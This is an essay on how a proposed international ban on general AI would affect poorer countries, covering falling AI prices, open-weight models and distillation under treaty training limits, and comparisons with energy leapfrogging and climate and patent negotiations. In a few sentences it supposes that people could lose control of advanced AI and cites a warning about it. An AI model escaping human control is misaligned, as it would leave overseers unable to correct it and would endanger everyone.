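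In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question for an AI model to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If a clinic network asked one question this hard at each of 400,000 visits a year, about as many as Penda has, its annual bill would have fallen from $120,000 to $160.

Suppose AI prices would have kept falling 13-fold a year, but a ban held them flat for five years. AI of a given ability would then cost 13^5, or about 371,000, times as much as it would have without the ban.

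That is probably too high. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of ability falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, and the part due to better algorithms at about threefold. The table applies three of these rates to a job that costs $20 today, such as a long task for an AI agent. With a complete freeze, the job would still cost $20 in five years.

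| Yearly fall that the ban prevents | Total fall over five years | Price without the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (better algorithms only) | 243-fold | 8 cents |
| 4.7-fold (rate after two years) | 2,293-fold | 0.9 cents |
| 13-fold (average rate) | 371,293-fold | 0.005 cents |

The rates might not have lasted five years anyway. Readers of Roodman and Bye's article also pointed out that investors may be subsidising current prices, and that finished work needs retries, checks and human approval, whose cost probably falls more slowly.

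Even so, the lowest rate makes a large difference to anything that is still expensive. Few rural clinics could pay $20 for a detailed review of a patient's case, but many could pay 8 cents. A freeze would matter much less where AI is already cheap. Penda's assistant costs 4 cents per patient, so a lower price could save the clinics at most 4 cents per patient.

### Which price cuts would continue

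No ban would stop every cause of falling AI prices, but the MIRI draft's research limits would cover better training methods and more efficient chips, which are probably the two most important causes over the long run.

Companies could still compete on price. But *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* points out that competition can cut prices only to the competitive level, while innovation could keep lowering them for longer. Developers could also distil existing models with methods they already know. Better software for running finished models is a grey area, because some of the techniques also make training cheaper.

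A ban might even make existing AI cheaper for a while. Companies could no longer train frontier models, which would free huge numbers of chips to run older models for customers. Their engineers would also have more time to make those models useful. Nobody appears to have estimated the size of this effect, and it would fade as the chips wore out if the agreement's council kept chip production low.

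### How far existing open-weight models would go

Supporters of the MIRI draft could reply that poorer countries would keep every open-weight model they have already downloaded and could adapt these models to their needs. This is a good answer for many of the uses the World Bank describes.

Much adaptation needs no training. Developers can connect a model to a database of local documents, which it searches before answering. Buenos Aires did this with Boti, a WhatsApp chatbot that helps people with more than 1,300 government procedures. A health ministry could keep an old model up to date by adding new treatment guidelines to its database.

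Distillation would also fit within the limits. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens and developers trained the 7-billion-parameter student on each example twice, the training would take about 3.4 × 10^20 operations. That is a thirtieth of the level at which the draft requires permission, and 16 H100s could complete the training in about six hours.

Larger projects would soon reach the draft's limits on training. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence and more than 60 institutions built Latam-GPT by training Meta's Llama 3 further on a large amount of new data. A similar project using the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could train on about 24 billion tokens without permission and 240 billion with it. The Indian company Sarvam AI trained models from scratch after the government gave it access to more than 4,000 H100 chips for six months. That many chips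 could reach the draft's limit on new models in about three days.

African languages are a harder case. The World Bank reports that language models are about 45 percentage points less accurate in 16 African languages than in English and French. ChatGPT recognises only 10 to 20 per cent of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million Nigerians speak. Extra training on an existing model can help, but a model built mainly for the Latin alphabet may break words in other scripts into meaningless fragments, and developers may then need to train a new model from scratch. The draft treaty would allow them, with permission, to train a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 24 trillion tokens, and they would usually run out of digital text before reaching that limit.

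Existing models are less help with abilities that no model has yet. A small model that learns from a larger one can approach its teacher's level, but it would probably stop improving near there without a better teacher or new training methods. Getting that far might take a year or more, since the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Poorer countries would lose little if AI in 2026 is already good enough for most clinics and schools, but they could lose a great deal if they need AI that can safely treat patients where there is no clinician.

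The World Bank also worries that old models will become useless for detecting fraud and cyberattacks as criminals get better tools. An effective ban would reduce this problem, because it would hold back the criminals' models too.

### Who supplies the models

Poorer countries can't count on a steady supply of better open-weight models even without a ban. The World Bank reports that 56 per cent of the new models that Stanford researchers class as notable had open weights in 2020, compared with about 40 per cent in 2025. Meta, whose Llama 3 is the basis of Latam-GPT, paused work on its most powerful open model and released a newer model, Muse Spark, without its weights.

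Developers in Singapore, India, Chile and the United Arab Emirates publish open models, as does Lelapa AI, which built a small model for five African languages. But the strongest open-weight models now come from China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares leading companies by how people vote when they see two models' answers side by side. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 points, Alibaba's 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424. On this scale, a 79-point lead means people would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's about 61 per cent of the time. Stanford HAI also reports that the gap between open and closed models briefly disappeared in 2024 but reopened in 2025.

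The MIRI draft would stop DeepSeek from training another model as large as DeepSeek-V3, so poorer countries would lose new closed models and their best source of new open-weight ones. Aguirre's plan would let companies keep training better teacher models, but its limits on releasing them could prevent developers in Nairobi or Santiago from using them.

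## Where the energy and AI cases agree and differ

The table compares the main cases by Thurber's three marks of a successful leapfrog and by who controlled the supply. The last row is partly a prediction, because no country has lived under a ban on general AI.

| Case | What people skipped | Proven elsewhere first? | Avoided costly infrastructure? | As good for the user? | Who controlled supply |
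|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones in Kenya | The household landline | Yes | Yes | Yes, or better | Operators in Kenya, partly foreign-owned |
| M-Pesa | Bank visits for everyday payments | No | Some bank branches | For payments only | Safaricom, under Kenyan regulators |
| Small solar systems in Bangladesh and Bihar | The grid, for a few years | Yes | Only until the grid arrived | No | Local installers |
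| Solar panels in Pakistan | Some diesel pumps | Yes | Little, as the power stations already existed | By day | Chinese manufacturers |
| Electric cars in China | Little, as China built petrol cars first | Only partly | No | For many buyers | Chinese companies |
| Electric cars in Ethiopia | Petrol cars, for some buyers | Yes | No, as they need chargers | For many people in the capital | Mainly Chinese manufacturers |
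| X-ray software for tuberculosis | An expert reader | Partly | No, but it saved training readers | The best products, for this task | Software companies, some of them Indian |
| AI monsoon forecasts in India | A supercomputer | Partly | Yes, but not satellites or weather stations | For the monsoon's arrival | Google and a European weather centre |
| AI assistant in Kenyan clinics | Nothing, as it added a second opinion | No | No | Not a replacement for a specialist | OpenAI |
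| Narrow AI under a ban on general AI | General AI | For some tasks | The largest data centres | Unknown | Under the MIRI draft, largely the United States and China |

Narrow AI looks most like a leapfrog when it replaces a single scarce resource, such as an expert reader or a supercomputer. Even in those cases, people still relied on older equipment, just as the first mobile callers relied on other people's landlines.

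A few foreign suppliers dominate both fields. China makes most of the world's solar panels. The United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, according to Under Development, a blog on poorer countries. But buyers of solar panels depend less on their supplier after the sale. A panel on a Pakistani roof keeps working if its maker goes bankrupt, while a clinic that uses a chatbot over the internet could suddenly lose access. An open-weight model on the clinic's own computer would keep working, like the panel, so a government that worries about being cut off might prefer one even if it is somewhat weaker.

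### Skipping an old technology or stopping before a new one

Kenyans who skipped landlines moved to a newer technology, as do countries that build solar farms instead of coal plants. Under a ban on general AI, poorer countries would use narrow AI and forgo the newer technology, so "leapfrogging" is a misleading name for what they would do. They would also find it harder than Ethiopia's drivers to know what they were missing.

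Supporters of a ban can reply that the order matters little if the substitute is good enough, and that they are mostly asking for a delay. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that broad limits would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, so most proposals envision an end to the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for ending the agreement they propose. Researchers might need a years-long record of solving alignment problems, and experts might have to agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Governments could also demand progress on unemployment and the concentration of power.

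In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark compares general AI to a drug that regulators haven't approved yet. Companies could sell it once they had shown it was safe, and he thinks it would be worth waiting "another couple of decades" if necessary.

Suppose general AI would raise a poor country's growth in income per person from 4 to 6 per cent a year. Over 20 years without general AI, income would multiply by 2.19 (1.04^20) instead of 3.21 (1.06^20), leaving people about 32 per cent poorer than they could have been. The country might make up some of this loss later by copying what others have learned. But that would not help people who had died in the meantime of diseases that general AI could have cured.

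Aguirre answers in Keep The Future Human that if the world waits, almost everyone can still have the benefits later, but if it rushes and loses control, everyone could lose everything. This is a strong argument if the risk of catastrophe is substantial, because poor people would die in the catastrophe too. It also depends on the wait ending. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would have great influence over when it ended, and their citizens could wait with less hardship than people in poor countries.

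### Electricity is interchangeable, but AI tools are not

A kilowatt-hour from a solar panel runs a grain mill as well as one from a coal plant. Solar power isn't always available, but batteries or other power stations can make up for that. In his Energy for Growth Hub memo, Thurber counts large wind and solar farms as a successful leapfrog for cheap bulk power. They make up more than 20 per cent of Kenya's generating capacity, a much higher share than rich countries had at the same stage.

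Adding more narrow AI doesn't fill its gaps the way adding more clean energy can. A clinic with ten times as much X-ray software still can't use it to check a prescription. The clinic needs a different tool for each task, or a person who can do what the software can't.

One reply is to build many narrow tools. In *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* (2023), Karl von Wendt argues that narrow systems working with each other and with people "could achieve almost anything for us", including new technologies and scientific advances. He concedes that developing them all might cost more than building one superintelligence that could do the rest of the work itself, and that they might never match a superintelligence that shared human values.

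The extra cost is a bigger problem for poorer countries, because companies will build first for customers who can pay. Von Wendt also warns that interacting narrow systems could together become something like general AI, with the same dangers. A collection of tools is less obviously safe the more completely it replaces general AI.

Aguirre's better reply is to allow more than narrow AI. His "tools" include combinations of systems that people can monitor, and general systems at human level as long as they aren't also highly capable and autonomous. An AI assistant for nurses could easily qualify. This brings the substitute much closer to functional equivalence, but only because it drops the simple rule of "narrow AI only".

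Aguirre also argues that physics doesn't need an AI nuclear physicist because "we have those", and that biologists and doctors mainly need better tools. This is much truer of Boston than of rural Malawi, because a tool that makes specialists more productive doesn't help a district that has none. The AI that could help such a district most might have to work with little expert supervision, and greater autonomy is one of the things Aguirre wants to restrict.

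General-purpose models don't automatically fill this gap either. *Under Development* reports that foundation models from 2025 (large models trained on very broad data) scored under 20 per cent on a West African dataset for some neglected tropical diseases. Narrow systems can fail for the same reason. Developers rated one skin-disease app about 70 per cent accurate, but when researchers tried it on dark skin in Uganda, its top five diagnoses included the right one only 17 per cent of the time. For both kinds of AI, somebody has to collect data from the people who will use it.

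### Using AI adds less to the danger than building it

Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever people emit it, so every coal or gas plant adds to the harm. Poor countries' contribution can still be small. The Energy for Growth Hub calculated that if everyone in sub-Saharan Africa tripled their electricity use and all the new power came from natural gas, the extra emissions would equal 0.62 per cent of the world's annual total, less than Spain emits.

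With AI, supporters of a ban most fear the danger that comes from building more capable systems. A clinical officer who asks an existing model about a child's fever brings nobody noticeably closer to superintelligence. This makes it easier to justify letting poorer countries use existing models than letting them burn gas. The MIRI draft reflects this by restricting training much more than use.

Customers help pay for the next model, but Penda's Kenyan clinics would pay a negligible amount for their AI assistant compared with what the biggest American AI companies spend on infrastructure.

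A more serious objection is that poorer countries might help build dangerous AI. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, describe how this could happen. Foreign companies could train dangerous models in data centres there, local developers could make open-weight models more dangerous by training them further, and local workers could supply the human feedback that companies use in training. India had already built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, four of which ranked among the world's 500 most powerful. These are good reasons to include poorer countries in limits on training, but they don't justify stopping schools there from using chatbots.

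People can also misuse a finished model. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations?* raises the possibility of a company releasing a model without realising what insurgents in a conflict zone could do with it. Poorer countries could be among the victims, so they have their own reasons to want some models restricted.

The case for leaving existing models alone also weakens as they improve. A poorer country could reasonably expect to keep the AI it uses today, but perhaps not the best AI available on the day a ban takes effect.

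### Whether the substitute would keep improving

Rich countries' subsidies helped make solar cheaper. A ban on general AI could have the opposite effect on narrow AI, its substitute, because narrow AI and small models benefit from some of the research the ban would stop.

How much they benefit is disputed. Earlier researchers estimated that better methods made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by training small models with and without the main innovations and measuring how much computing each innovation saved.

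The innovations they tested accounted for a gain of less than tenfold in small models. They estimated that others accounted for less than another tenfold, making the total less than a hundredfold. Spread evenly over the 11 years, the two estimates are:

*earlier estimate: 22,000^(1/11) = 2.5-fold a year*

*Gundlach and colleagues, small models: less than 100^(1/11) = 1.5-fold a year*

Most of the remaining gain depended on training at a large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less computing than an older design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better methods have helped developers with a lot of computing power more than they have helped smaller developers.

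This has mixed implications for poorer countries. A small X-ray model trained on its own data may have gained little from the research behind giant chatbots, so it might lose little if that research stopped. But a small language model that learns from a large one benefits from some of the large model's improvements, and a ban would reduce that benefit. A cap on training would also make some new methods less useful, because their main benefits might appear only above the cap.

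These conclusions are tentative. Gundlach and colleagues' own models had at most 29 million parameters, so their results for larger models are extrapolations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates gains of four- to fivefold a year for two families of Meta's models, but its margins of error are wide, and its data were insufficient to test whether gains depend on scale. Both analyses concern language models, and neither shows what would happen to weather models or X-ray software.

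Aguirre argues that if companies couldn't build ever-larger models, they would make smaller ones better, more diverse and more specialised. This seems likely, since they would still have customers and skilled engineers. But those engineers would have less new general research to build on, and companies would still have little reason to design products for people with almost no money.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, proposed a way round that last problem in Project Syndicate in April 2020. He called for a "Green Revolution for AI", named after the new crop varieties that greatly increased harvests in countries such as Mexico and India. American foundations paid for some of the original research, but most of the intellectual leadership came from developing countries. For example, two Indian agronomists worked with Western researchers at an institute in the Philippines to develop IR8,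 a high-yielding rice.

A similar programme could support narrow AI as German subsidies supported solar, by paying for work before a market exists. Aguirre suggests that the American government invest heavily in AI for science, but he doesn't make a ban conditional on this or propose directing the money to poorer countries' needs. Without such funding, a ban would remove the riskier technology and leave the development of narrow AI to the market.

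### A ban that also binds rich countries

Poorer countries have an obvious grievance about fossil fuels. The Energy for Growth Hub reports that sub-Saharan Africa, excluding South Africa, has produced half a per cent of all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. The United States alone has produced 25 per cent. Rich countries that refuse to fund gas plants in Africa are withholding something that helped to make them rich.

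A worldwide ban on general AI would be fairer in this respect, because rich countries would give it up before enjoying its benefits. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead in AI as one downside of their plan. If rich countries would otherwise gain the most from general AI, a ban could also narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

But the same rules can still affect countries differently. Rich countries would start the ban with more doctors, more data centres and the companies that own the best existing models. They could also dominate enforcement. Tegmark writes that once the United States and China had adopted safety standards, they would have an incentive to collaborate on "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world to follow suit". He wants to stop AI companies from moving to countries with weak or corrupt governments. That is a real concern, but those governments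 might see the policy as coercion.

Climate negotiators dealt with unequal starting points by asking less of poorer countries. At the Paris talks in 2015, India argued that developing countries needed room to grow and that rich ones should make the deepest emissions cuts. Under the final agreement, developed countries "should" take the lead with absolute, economy-wide reductions, while developing countries are only encouraged to move towards such targets. Abungu and colleagues credit much of this to pressure from India and its supporters.

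A ban on general AI couldn't easily offer poorer countries the same leniency. Climate damage depends on total emissions, so an agreement can achieve a lot even if some countries do little, but a single superintelligence could endanger everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Letting poorer countries build general AI while others could not would therefore defeat the purpose of the ban.

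Any special treatment would have to come in other forms, such as money, chips or access to models. Medicine offers a better precedent than climate policy. In the 1990s, a World Trade Organization agreement required all members to protect patents for at least 20 years. As HIV spread, South Africa and other developing countries argued that public health should come first. In 2001, members affirmed that governments could license other companies to make patented medicines without the owner's consent. From 2003, countries that couldn't make the drugs themselves could import the cheaper copies.

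Poorer countries could try to negotiate something similar for AI, accepting the same limits on training as everyone else in return for a right to run, adapt and share existing models cheaply. They would have the most leverage before signing, though the United States and China could also pressure those that held out.

### Whether poorer countries need general AI

Tegmark and Aguirre think people everywhere can get nearly all they want from AI without general AI. *The Hopium Wars* lists customised education among the benefits Tegmark expects from tool AI. Aguirre says tool AI can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants", but he admits that cures for some diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

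Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals, so general AI could also count as a tool if researchers learned to control it. His claim about tool AI therefore covers much more than X-ray readers and weather models, and evidence that those work well supports only a small part of it.

Other people already regard advanced AI as essential for development. Abungu, Malonza and Adan point to a 2018 report by Access Partnership and the University of Pretoria, which cited a projection that AI could double economic growth in countries such as the United States and China by 2035. The two organisations argued that even a fraction of that increase would transform African economies. Abungu and colleagues call the belief that highly capable AI will drive development understandable, "even if not entirely accurate". They worry that this belief could lead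 governments to support weaker international rules and to relax their own data and labour laws to attract AI companies.

They recommend including poorer countries in negotiations from the start and making sure their officials understand the risks. This is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the belief is true. The 2018 projection only weakly supports that belief, because it covered AI in general, and a country could get some of that growth from narrow AI or existing models.

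Other writers argue that general AI could make poorer countries worse off. In his Project Syndicate article, Acemoglu describes AI that replaces workers as an "inappropriate technology" for countries such as India and Brazil, where labour is plentiful and capital is expensive. He would prefer AI that helps teachers, health workers and farmers do their jobs better.

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar argument to trade. Many poorer countries compete by offering cheap labour. If AI can do telemarketing and computer support, companies in rich countries may stop sending that work abroad, and better robots could later have the same effect on manufacturing. The paper also warns of worse wars, stronger dictatorships, mass manipulation, cultural domination and people losing control of AI.

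Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, are more concerned about exclusion than about lost jobs. They expect advanced AI to help decide who gets loans, insurance, contracts and government help, and to favour people whose work leaves reliable digital records. A woman who sells vegetables for cash, for example, could lose out even if AI never replaces her work. A lender's AI can't assess her business, so it turns her down. Without a loan, she can't expand into the kind of business that keeps records, so the next lender has no more information about her than the first.

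Lechuga López and Lara don't test this hypothesis with data. Mobile money may also be a partial remedy, since it can give informal traders a record of their payments. But the mechanism is plausible and doesn't require general AI, so a ban on general AI would remove only part of the problem. Lechuga López and Lara say that similar effects are already visible in current systems, and a lender could exclude the vegetable seller with a narrow credit-scoring program. Acemoglu was also criticising existing automation when he wrote in 2020.

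These arguments also support a worldwide ban much better than they support a poor country's decision to give up general AI alone. An Indian call centre loses its American customers when American companies automate the work, whether or not anyone in India uses the same AI. If India abstained alone, its exports would still suffer, and it would lose whatever benefits general AI could bring to its hospitals and schools. If every country abstained, the call centre would at least not lose work to general AI.

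*Under Development* gives another reason to think that poorer countries have less to gain. AI currently helps most with office work, but about 57 per cent of workers in low-income countries are in agriculture, compared with 3 per cent in high-income ones. Many of the problems in poorer countries also have causes that better advice can't remove. Finding a tumour early does little for a patient who can't get chemotherapy. This argument applies best to AI that only gives advice. General AI might also help people make drugs more cheaply or design better equipment, though somebody would still have to pay for these and deliver them.

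The best case for general AI is almost the reverse. Countries with the fewest doctors, engineers and teachers would gain the most if expert help became cheap everywhere. Lechuga López and Lara describe a future in which where a person is born no longer matters because everyone can get the same diagnosis, education and advice. They think it more likely that people with money, good infrastructure and connections would benefit while informal workers fell further behind. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is more hopeful and wants individuals everywhere to have powerful personal AI. The Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone* objects that companies can't simply hand out access to "everyone", and that wide access to superintelligence wouldn't necessarily be good for humanity.
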